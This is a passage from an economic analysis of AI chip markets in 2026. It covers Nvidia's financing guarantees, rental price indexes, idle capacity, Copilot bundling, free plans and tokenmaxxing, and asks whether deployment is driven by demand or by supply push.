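6. Outside investors could pay for much of that equipment. Nvidia has formed partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI labs' infrastructure.
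7. OpenAI pays for the site and the equipment out of its customers' payments and the money it raises from investors, one of which is Nvidia.

Nvidia has good reason to take this risk. At its current gross margins, a single round of equipment would earn it roughly $110 billion to $150 billion, more than it could lose under the guarantee. But OpenAI is most likely to default during an AI slump, when Nvidia would find it hard to attract another tenant and other customers would be cutting their orders too. Nvidia says its risk is limited because other customers could use the equipment, but that is much less true in an industry-wide slump than if a single lab failed.

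Kress rejects the term "circular financing". She argues that the labs have more customers than they can serve and are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, so the financing removes an obstacle to growth. Companies with good prospects but short histories often struggle to borrow, and a supplier that knows the business well may judge them better than a bank can. Whether she is right depends on whether OpenAI's users will pay enough to cover the full cost of the campus. If they do, Nvidia will never have to pay out on its guarantee, which will have brought forward an investment that demand justified. Otherwise, the guarantee will have led to chip sales and computing capacity that demand alone would not have supported.

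US securities regulators have also begun an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Reporters have not established the inquiry's precise focus, so it isn't evidence either way on whether these deals inflate demand.

### Debt, and chips as security

Hyperscalers are finding it harder to pay for their data centres from their profits on advertising, shopping and software, which once covered them easily. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of the four companies (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its market value in a day after its October results,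 partly because of slower growth in search advertising. Advertising pays for much of Google's investment in AI.

Neoclouds depend on loans from the start, and some use their chips as security. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. These lenders are betting on the chips' future rent, and they protect themselves by also claiming the income from the borrower's customer contracts. This works well when the customer is Microsoft, but if the customer is a lab that relies on new investment to pay its bills, the loan, the contract and the chips could all lose value at the same time.

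Loans secured by chips can speed up a boom, because high rents raise the chips' value and so let their owners borrow more to buy more chips. In a slump the same process runs in reverse, and the chips that lenders repossess return to the market when demand is weak.

### Investors' money and users' money

When a lab pays full cost for its chips, its spending counts as demand pull in the rental market, even if the money comes from investors rather than users.

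A lab that rented 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, solely to answer its users' questions, would pay about $2.2 billion a year. If its users paid $1.2 billion, investors would cover the other $1 billion. To break even, the lab would have to raise its prices by about 80 per cent. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, use would then fall by almost half, and the lab would need only about 52,000 chips. Investors' money would therefore account for the other 48,000, even though everyone in the rental market was paying full cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab would still need about 74,000 chips.

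Some of the spending that investors cover subsidises today's users, but some pays for the chips that labs rent to train future models. This training spending is based on expected demand, much like a data centre planned three years ahead. It will reflect actual user demand only if people later pay enough to cover the cost of both training and running the models.

Venture investment in AI companies is now large enough to affect the whole AI hardware market. Nvidia estimates that these companies raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that they spend about 70 per cent of such funding on computing. That would be at least $280 billion, close to the roughly $305 billion that the four hyperscalers spent on capital equipment in the same six months. The comparison is loose, because labs will spend the money over several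 years and some of it came from Nvidia and the cloud companies. Still, much of the cloud revenue and contracted backlog that looks like customer demand may depend on investors' expectations. If those investors stopped funding the labs, chip orders could fall sharply even if people used AI as much as before.

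## What do chip rental prices and idle chips show?

Accelerator rental prices vary widely by provider. In July 2026, renting an H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that most price series track, cost from $1.38 an hour at small cloud companies to $12.29 at hyperscalers, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). To apply the price-and-quantity test, we first need to know which of these prices responds to scarcity.

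### Who rents chips, and for how long

On-demand renters pay by the hour and can stop whenever they like. Providers also sell spot or interruptible capacity, which they can take back at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers usually keep the on-demand price fixed for a long time. They cut it if too many chips are idle and raise it if none are left, so in a shortage, on-demand chips sell out before their price rises.

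Most chip rental spending goes to contracts of six months or longer, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately, often with about a quarter of the price paid in advance. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage. Start-ups and smaller AI labs rent for that length, and so do larger buyers when they need more chips than they have reserved.

Leading AI labs sign most of the four- and five-year contracts. Each contract usually covers 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that neoclouds earn yearly percentage returns in the teens on most of these projects. That is more than a hyperscaler needs but less than the 20 per cent that CloudRift assumed for a medium-sized company, so five-year rents are probably close to full cost.

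### Why the indexes disagree

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. The first gives the range that covers the middle half of one-year contract prices, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and other market participants. The second, described in the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly average of prices from clouds and marketplaces that also includes survey data.

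| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

Between October and March, the midpoint of the one-year range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, or 38 per cent, while the composite index fell by four cents. The index could hide a rise that began in neoclouds' private contracts because it gives extra weight to hyperscalers, rejects implausibly large jumps and phases in new survey results. On-demand H100s had also sold out by February, so by then some listed prices were for chips that customers could not rent.

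The indexes also differ on how far prices fell before that. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, from October 2025, cited an 88 per cent fall in the price of an H100 instance since January 2024. Over roughly the same period, SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by half and its one-year contract price by less than 40 per cent.

Ornn's index follows completed rental deals, while AIMultiple's takes the median of the prices posted by 69 providers. On 1 December 2026, S&P Global's Platts division launched 16 daily prices (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips, in dollars per chip-hour and per million output tokens. Having both units should make it easier to separate the effects of chip scarcity from those of better software.

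The survey of one-year contracts is the best of these for testing whether supply pushes deployment, because it covers new deals in the part of the market where buyers compete for spare chips. But SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps AI labs find chips, so it stands to gain from a busy market. Outsiders also can't check its survey answers.

### Rents fall towards full cost, 2023 to October 2025

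The price of a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. Owners kept installing more chips during this period, so use rose as the price fell, and supply grew faster than demand. The evidence for supply push depends on whether the price also fell below full cost.

Suppose an H100 and its share of the networking cost $35,000, and that it costs 40 cents an hour to run, as in the earlier example. If the owner also has to recover 24 per cent of the purchase price each year to cover loss of value and a return on the investment, as Epoch AI assumes, the full cost is $1.36 an hour. For a smaller company that needs a 20 per cent return, it is $1.74. If the owner paid $45,000 at the height of the 2023 shortage, these costs rise to $1.63 and $2.12.

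The October midpoint of $1.70 is within this range. At that price, an owner with cheap finance covered its full cost, but a neocloud that had borrowed heavily to buy at the top of the market did not. SemiAnalysis describes operators in this period as competing hard on price to keep their chips busy before better ones arrived. Supply push begins this way, but any effect on AI use was probably small, since rents were only a little below full cost and only for some owners. Rents were still several times the running cost.

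Many people in the industry expected rents to keep falling. Nvidia was delivering its Blackwell chips, which produce tokens much more cheaply, and analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that older chips would last six years. The Techzine article came out in the month the one-year price reached its low.

### Rents rise, even for old chips

Rents rose instead, and SemiAnalysis attributes most of the rise to demand. People were making more use of open models, image and video generators, and agents that run many steps at once. By March 2026 it was nearly impossible to find an H100, H200 (an improved H100) or B200 (a Blackwell chip) to rent for any length of time. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had first signed two or three years earlier, and others paid Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

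Supply also grew more slowly than planned. Memory prices jumped in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators delayed or abandoned new sites because they no longer expected a good enough return. So rents rose partly because fewer chips were installed than planned, and not only because demand grew. This is still the opposite of supply push, because the higher rents kept some users out. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, blames the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel products.

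Rental prices rose fastest for newer chips. Tunguz reports that the B200's price on Ornn's index went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Its premium over the older generation widened from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the older chip's price also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15. He notes that price jumps since September 2025 have come with or after major model releases. This may indicate a link, but companies now release major models so often that many jumps would fall near one by chance.

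By August, the median posted price was $3.38 for an H100, $4.47 for an H200 and $6.22 for a B200, according to AIMultiple figures quoted by Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power. In late November, H200s were renting for $6.53 in completed deals, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the rental market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52. Prices clearly rose, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain because the figures come from different indexes.

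A Blackwell chip's full cost is about $2 an hour if Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt data centre is spread over 480,000 chips. That count scales up SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts. If building the site cost $60 billion, as Jensen Huang said in August, rather than Epoch AI's $38 billion, the full cost would be about $3.10 an hour. That is probably too high for Blackwell, because Huang's figure reflects newer equipment and higher prices. The $9.52 rent for a B200 was more than three times even this higher estimate.

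For most of 2026, chip rental prices and use rose together, and rents for new deals were far above full cost. This is clear evidence that demand was pulling deployment.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies would also pay more than the current rate to secure chips for later, so long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand rental. In April, Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, launched a forward curve, an estimate of future on-demand prices. Other renters began to buy chips. In early November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described companies that had only ever resold rented capacity and now couldn't find enough of it.

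### The turn in November 2026

SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centres in and around Memphis, was the first large owner to cut prices. Parekh, citing a late November SemiAnalysis note to clients, reports that SpaceX had been charging $15 to $15.50 an hour for small groups of Blackwell chips and now asked $10 to $12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. SpaceX's leases are mostly short, and either side can end its contracts with the large customers on 90 days' notice, so it has good reason to find new tenants before the next generation of Nvidia chips arrives in 2027.

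Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the current market rate of $6.53, whereas in April some buyers paid a premium for future chips. The discount suggests that SpaceX expects rents to fall. Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence about demand, since a lab that can get newer chips may give up older ones without using less computing overall.

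On Ornn's index, the B300 had fallen by 24 per cent since mid-October, the H200 by 16 per cent and the B200 by about 9 per cent since early November. But EconoTimes reported that the B200, H100 and H200 all rose in the week to 28 November, while the B300 fell by 5.7 per cent to $10.85.

SemiAnalysis' monthly figures, published in early December, showed that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10 per cent in November. This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

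### Glut or thaw?

Investors fear that the industry has started to build too much. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that is testing the assumption that demand is insatiable. Parekh cites a June JPMorgan forecast that companies will ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

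SemiAnalysis reads the same fall as a market starting to work again. For most of 2026, almost all new chips went straight into five-year contracts with big labs and hyperscalers, which found it easier to raise money. Few chips were left to rent for less than three years, so there were few deals and their prices were distorted. New supply has now arrived from three places:

- Nvidia is working with several neoclouds to bring more than 600 megawatts into use, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
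- SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts, which it plans to offer for short-term rental without waiting for customers to sign.
- A new US export rule has left about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting without a tenant.

Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. SemiAnalysis says deals are increasing as prices fall, which is what we would expect if new supply had reached buyers who previously could not get chips.

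A glut would also lower prices, and owners would sign more contracts as prices fell, so more deals aren't enough to tell a glut from an easing shortage. The level of rents is better evidence. At $10.85 an hour, a B300 still rents for about three and a half times the higher estimate of its full cost, and the H200s on offer at $5 would rent for more than twice the highest full cost estimated above for an H100. By the test, therefore, the shortage was easing in November and supply was not pushing deployment. If B300 rents kept falling by 10 per cent a month, they would take about a year to reach full cost.

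Next year's shipments could push rents down to full cost under some assumptions. JPMorgan's figures imply that those shipments will increase the number of chips delivered since the start of 2025 by about 88 per cent. If demand stood still and had an elasticity of 0.5, the B300's rent would fall to about $3.10, its estimated full cost. With demand still fixed but an elasticity of 1.1, it would fall to about $6.10. If renters wanted 88 per cent more chips at every price, it wouldn't fall at all. These estimates are rough because they count small and large chips equally and use elasticities from token sales rather than chip rentals. But they show that the outcome depends mostly on how fast demand grows in 2027.

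SpaceX's three gigawatts are the clearest case of building before customers commit. They equal about 75% of the equipment Nvidia ships in three months, which is modest for the whole industry but very large for a short-term market that had hardly any chips to rent. If demand is weaker than expected, owners like SpaceX, with short contracts and no guaranteed customers, will have to cut rental prices first.

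### Musk's two markets

EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports a claim by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that the rental market has split in two, with prices falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some large, tightly connected clusters. This is plausible. When thousands of chips train a large model, they must constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them waiting. A company can't assemble a training cluster from ten small groups in different buildings, however cheap they are. Small groups are good enough for many inference jobs, and far more sellers can offer them.

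Musk also says SpaceX urgently wants to rent GB300s to run its AI model, Grok, so that all the capacity it hasn't rented out at its own large data centre, Colossus 2, can go to training. He wants only chips that are already powered on. That fits a shortage of working capacity today, even if much more is coming.

But SpaceX is one of the largest companies renting out chips, and it benefits if customers believe that rents for large clusters are rising. Its own price cuts also fit poorly with Musk's account. They lowered the price of small groups of chips to roughly what the largest customers pay, so small customers had been paying more than large ones. And SpaceX is offering a discount on a very large cluster, the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up. Musk may be right about the newest chips, but nobody has published an index that separates large clusters from small ones, so outsiders can't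 check.

### How many chips are idle?

A glut should also leave chips idle, at least until owners cut their prices. But a chip can be idle because nobody has rented it, because its owner can't plug it in, or because whoever rented it isn't using it. Only the first case is direct evidence that supply exceeds demand at the asking price.

SemiAnalysis' survey is the best evidence on unrented chips, and it showed on-demand H100s sold out from February to April 2026. The late-November reports of unsold servers suggest weaker demand, but they don't include a count. A seller may have unsold servers because it is holding out for October's prices, and it will find buyers once it accepts less. The chips affected by the export rule are unrented for a reason unrelated to demand for AI. At SemiAnalysis' ratio, 300 megawatts would power about 144,000 GB300s.

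Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, has estimated that a large number of accelerators are sitting in warehouses. Nobody publishes a count of stored chips, so outsiders have to infer it, for example by comparing Nvidia's chip sales with the data centres known to be running. Some gap is normal because chips take time to ship, install and test. Nvidia now sells about four gigawatts of equipment each quarter. If chips take an average of three months to go from delivery to use, about four gigawatts of them, or roughly two million GB300s, will be waiting at any moment even if nothing has gone wrong. At six months, the figure is about 7.5 gigawatts. An estimate of stored chips therefore suggests trouble only if it is well above this normal backlog.

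A chip in a warehouse also can't push anyone to use AI. It earns no rent and produces no tokens, and while it sits idle, it worsens the shortage for everyone else. If it is idle for lack of power or buildings, it will add to supply later, perhaps at the same time as many others.

Idle rented chips are harder to interpret. During the spring shortage, customers held on to on-demand chips because they feared they wouldn't be able to get them again. Keeping spare chips is sensible for each company, but it leaves chips idle while other companies go without. Low utilisation inside companies can therefore result from scarcity.

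Measured utilisation also depends on the metric. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which a chip was running any program at all, so a chip doing a tenth of the work it could do may show 100 per cent. For inference, low utilisation doesn't necessarily mean that the owner bought too many chips, because demand varies over the day. A service that needs 100 chips at its busiest hour and an average of 50 over the day will use only half of its capacity. The owner can fill the quiet hours with research or with low-priced jobs that can wait. Selling those hours for less than full cost is ordinary business, as it is for airlines with seats that would otherwise be empty.

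Subletting can now also be a sign that companies have ordered too many chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided their clusters and sublet parts of them, which was easy because chips were so scarce. By the end of the year, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent them out. Brokers hear from companies with spare chips, so their accounts don't show how common this is. But it matters because these start-ups' orders counted as demand when they signed, and the same chips now count as supply.

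### Whose money pays the rent?

That reversal points to the test's main weakness, which is that rents show what AI companies will pay for chips, and many of those companies are spending investors' money. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the causes of the 2026 shortage. Anthropic and Google alone pay SpaceX billions of dollars a month in rent, according to Parekh, so a single lab's decision can move the market.

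Parekh reports that rents for the B200 rose by 48 per cent between late August and late November, while the prices users pay for Anthropic's tokens fell by 49 per cent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that AI already costs more to produce than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing.

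His conclusion doesn't follow from the price changes, which show only that margins are probably shrinking. Suppose serving a model used to cost 27 per cent of its price, the median in Zhang and colleagues' data, and that all of that cost was chip rent. If rents rise by 48 per cent and the price falls by 49 per cent, with no improvement in software, the cost becomes 78 per cent of the price. The developer still earns something on each token but has much less left for training. To keep its old margin, it would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens out of each chip, which is a lot in three months. Labs rent most of their chips on long contracts, so the higher rents on new deals would reach them only gradually.

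Users' spending is also less encouraging than rents. Phillips cites the lead economist at Ramp, a corporate card company, who says that spending growth is slowing fastest at the businesses that use AI the most, because cheaper models now do much of the work. Ramp's customers aren't typical of all businesses, and their spending is still growing. Even so, if users' spending grows more slowly while labs pay more for chips, labs must cover the difference with investors' money and lower margins. The rental market showed demand pull for most of 2026, but rents can't show how much of it came from users and how much from labs spending ahead of them.

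## Do people use AI because it is useful or because it is put in front of them?

According to the strong version of the supply-push claim, people end up using AI whether or not it is useful to them. Suppliers and employers can bring this about mainly by building AI into products people already need, selling it below cost, or pressing staff to use it. Spare hardware could be the reason for any of these, but so could rivalry between suppliers, pressure from investors, or managers' belief that AI will pay off.

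### How many firms and people use AI?

Estimates of AI use differ mainly because researchers count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of employers, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results. Ramp, a corporate card company, counts how many of its business customers pay for AI each month, and its economist Kharazian publishes the results in posts such as *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares both with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries.

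*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses a survey of individuals, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use worldwide.

| Source | Who counts as a user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US employers that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
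| Kharazian | US businesses on Ramp that paid for AI during the month | 56.8%, October 2026 |
| Benaich | People whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| Allen | Individuals in the US who use generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 |
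| Bengio and colleagues | People who use a leading AI system every week | At least 700 million, published February 2026 |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts AI use at 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 23.3 per cent among those with fewer than five.

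The wording of the question also affects how much AI use firms report. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12 per cent of the largest firms said yes. A few months after it began asking about any business function, about 30 per cent did. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. The national rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent and then rose to 25.0, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

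Comparing firms' plans with their later use gives a rough check on whether suppliers are pushing AI on them. According to TechInformed, just over 20 per cent of US businesses said in late 2025 that they expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. If suppliers had been pushing AI into many firms that had no plans for it, reported use should have exceeded expectations by more. But managers may not count an AI assistant that a supplier added to their email program.

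Most of this use is light. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1 per cent of firms spend a median of $10,200. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. TechInformed notes that Ramp's definition of AI spending includes renting GPUs, so some of the heaviest spenders may be companies that build AI.

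Bundles and free plans could explain why very many people use AI lightly, but they can't explain spending of $10,200 per employee. An employer's target for token use might explain that.

### Bundles

Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, is the best-documented bundle, because a regulator has taken Microsoft to court over it. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued in October 2025. According to its account:

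1. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. It announced that prices would rise at each customer's next renewal.
2. The Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179, rises of 45 and 29 per cent.
3. Microsoft emailed customers whose plans renewed automatically. The ACCC alleges that the emails left them only two choices, to pay the higher price or cancel.
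4. There was a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. Customers saw it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page.

The ACCC says Microsoft may have misled about 2.7 million people this way and that many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. After the case began, Microsoft told subscribers they could do nothing or switch to Classic and receive a refund (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). The UK's competition regulator opened a similar investigation in July 2026 (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026).

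If all 2.7 million subscribers renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would collect an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year. A subscriber who never opens Copilot pays the same as one who uses it daily, and costs Microsoft less. The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier can make people pay for AI they didn't ask for, but poor evidence of a company trying to fill idle chips, because a company with that aim would have given Copilot away and repeatedly prompted people to open it.

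Among business customers, access to AI can far exceed its use. Microsoft gives them some Copilot chat features free and charges extra for the full version. *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M* describes a leaked Microsoft memo, which The Decoder reported in July 2026. According to the memo, fewer than 4.5 per cent of the company's 450 million commercial customers paid for Copilot, and only 20 to 30 per cent of those used it every week. That is four to six million weekly users of the paid version, or about 1 per cent of Microsoft's commercial customers.

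Later that month, Microsoft said it had passed 30 million paid Copilot seats, as Fortune reported. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, puts that at about 7 per cent of commercial customers and adds that many of them were getting discounts of 20 to 40 per cent. By October, Microsoft had 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026). It gave no new figure for Copilot seats but said daily users had increased more than fivefold in a year, as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Microsoft didn't say how many daily users there were, so the total could still be small if it grew from a small base.

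Google made its Gemini assistant a standard part of Workspace, its office software for companies, and slightly raised the base price. The Information suggests that such offers could lead businesses to cancel ChatGPT or Claude. If so, bundling moves AI use between suppliers without adding much.

People have even less choice about AI answers in search. Google now shows an AI-written summary above the ordinary results for many searches. Users haven't asked for these summaries and don't pay for them, but each one adds to the number of tokens Google processes, whether the user finds it handy or scrolls past it. This comes closest to AI being used regardless of its usefulness, at least in the sense that it inflates usage statistics.

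Spare hardware doesn't explain these bundles well. When Foley wrote, Microsoft was still short of capacity and said that whatever it added was "immediately monetized". It couldn't rent out the chips it used to answer free Copilot questions. Chips were easier to get in late 2024, when the Australian bundle began, but rents still covered the full cost for most owners.

Competition is a better explanation than idle chips for why companies add AI to their products. A company whose customers spend all day in its software risks losing them to a chatbot, and adding its own is a cheap way to keep them. Investors may also play a part, since growing Copilot sales help Microsoft justify its capital spending to shareholders. Committing money to hardware can therefore lead a company to promote AI harder even when it has no idle chips.

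### Free and flat-rate plans

Most generative AI tools are free or nearly free to consumers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Free access attracts people who would use AI for almost anything, as well as people who would have paid for it. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from these tools beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion one year before. Economists call this consumer surplus and often measure it by asking how much money people would accept to go without a product.

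The total value rose by 54 per cent, but the value to the median user tripled. Unless the number of users fell, the average value per user rose by no more than 54 per cent, so the typical user has been catching up with those who value AI most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use free AI only because it is there. But people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so AI companies couldn't collect anything like $172 billion by charging users.

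Suppose a flat-rate plan costs $20 a month and each question costs the provider one cent to answer. A subscriber who asks 500 questions a month costs the provider $5, and one who asks 5,000 costs $50. With nine light users for every heavy one, the provider takes in $200 and spends $95. The heavy user still has no reason to hold back questions worth less than a cent. A flat-rate plan can therefore cover its computing costs and still encourage some use that subscribers would not pay for by the question.

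Free plans lose money on computing, but that doesn't mean companies offer them to use up spare hardware. In 2026, when chips were scarce, every free answer took up capacity that a paying customer could have used. AI companies kept their free plans anyway, probably because they feared losing users to rivals, and investors covered the losses.

Some suppliers have also been moving the other way. Microsoft's GitHub, a service for software developers, already charges for its AI agents by use. On 1 December Microsoft made usage-based billing the default for eligible services in the small-business version of Copilot, with a spending limit that can be set to zero. A supplier with idle chips would have good reason to make its flat-rate allowances more generous, whereas metering makes more sense when each extra job adds to the supplier's costs.

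To see whether users as a group cover the cost of serving them, we would need to compare AI companies' revenue with their computing bills. Stanford HAI reports that leading AI companies' revenue has reached a meaningful scale, but that their spending on computing has also risen significantly. But that spending includes training. A company that earned $10 billion, spent $6 billion answering users and spent another $6 billion training new models would lose $2 billion, even though its revenue exceeded the cost of serving users by $4 billion.

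Sales by the token seem to cover the cost of serving users, since the median gross margin that Zhang and colleagues used was 73 per cent. The subsidy more likely goes to free users and the heaviest subscribers. AI companies seldom publish the split between training and serving users, so outsiders can't tell how large the subsidy is.

### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, employees at several technology companies began using as many tokens as possible because their use was being tracked, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. Munis (2026) describes a leaderboard at Meta that tracked token use among its more than 85,000 employees and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Salesforce engineers had minimum spending targets and a desktop widget that updated their total every fifteen minutes, according to Generative AI for Curious People's *Tokenmaxxing*.

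Fortune reported in May that staff at Amazon ran Amazon's AI tool on trivial tasks to move up the company's ranking. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to hit usage figures they treated as targets.

Tokenmaxxing fits the phrase "regardless of usefulness" better than any other example, because some of these tokens produced nothing that anyone wanted. But the companies that encouraged it had reasons unrelated to spare chips. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, explains that its supporters wanted to change the habits of sceptical developers. In one survey, about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI's output only "a little" or "not at all". Investors encouraged tokenmaxxing too. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, said "We all should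 be tokenmaxxing" (quoted in Built In's *Tokenmaxxing Explained*). Sequoia invests in AI companies and has its own leaderboard.

Three facts count against hardware as the cause:

- Salesforce and other software companies buy AI by the token, so wasted tokens raise their bills.
- An employee set up Meta's leaderboard independently and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model. Meta was therefore probably paying another company for many of the tokens it counted.
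- The craze peaked in the spring, when on-demand chips had sold out. Trivial jobs were taking up capacity that someone else would have paid for.

Amazon and Meta soon scrapped the tracking, and Amazon's Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Fortune, which reported this in July, also reported that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget within about four months.

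Tokenmaxxing also exposes a weakness in the full-cost benchmark. If an employer pays the normal price for a million pointless tokens, the purchase counts as demand pull because the buyer was willing to pay, even if the buyer was wrong about what the tokens were worth.

### What happens when the push stops?

The best way to tell whether people use AI because it is useful is to stop pushing it and see who keeps using it. For a bundled product, that means selling it with and without AI, at different prices, and making the choice obvious. Microsoft's refund offer in Australia comes close, but customers who ignored the email stayed on the Copilot plan, so the number who stayed would overstate the number who wanted Copilot. An offer that left everyone on Classic unless they chose Copilot would be a much better test.

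GitHub is the most useful case so far for judging the effect of subsidised prices. Use of credits, the units in which GitHub bills for its AI agents, more than doubled after it began charging by use, so developers kept using the agents. But Microsoft announced this itself and gave no totals, and agents use more credits as they take on longer jobs. The GPT-5.6 promotion on OpenRouter gave a more mixed result, since most customers dropped the discounted models when it ended but total use still rose.

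Heavy use also seems to have outlasted the leaderboards. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that median monthly spending among its top 1 per cent of firms fell by 9.7 per cent in August, to $7,205 per employee. By October it had risen to $10,200. These figures cover few firms, and Ramp often revises them. Most of the firms are also venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services, so their spending after the mandates ended doesn't show what they would do if their investors' money ran out.

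Ramp has heard from businesses that now set a cheaper model as the company-wide default. Buyers do this when they want the work done and have begun to care about the bill, since a company that only wanted high usage figures would have no reason to.

Payments across the industry are also growing. Stripe, an online payment processor, tracks nearly 20,000 businesses that sell AI products. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that payments to them rose by 103 per cent in the year to 8 November, compared with 33 per cent for other online software companies. Payments to the median AI business rose by 41 per cent. Growth has slowed from an annual rate of about 140 per cent a few months earlier to about 80 per cent over the latest 13 weeks. The index caps each company's weight at 5 per cent, so no single company can account for the rise, but some of the customers are themselves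 AI start-ups spending investors' money.

Use is growing faster than spending. In October, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 21 per cent, while their spending on tokens rose by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. This implies that they bought roughly 28 per cent more tokens in a single month. They got much more AI for almost the same money, which doesn't show that they valued the total much more highly. A price elasticity of demand of about one would produce a similar result.

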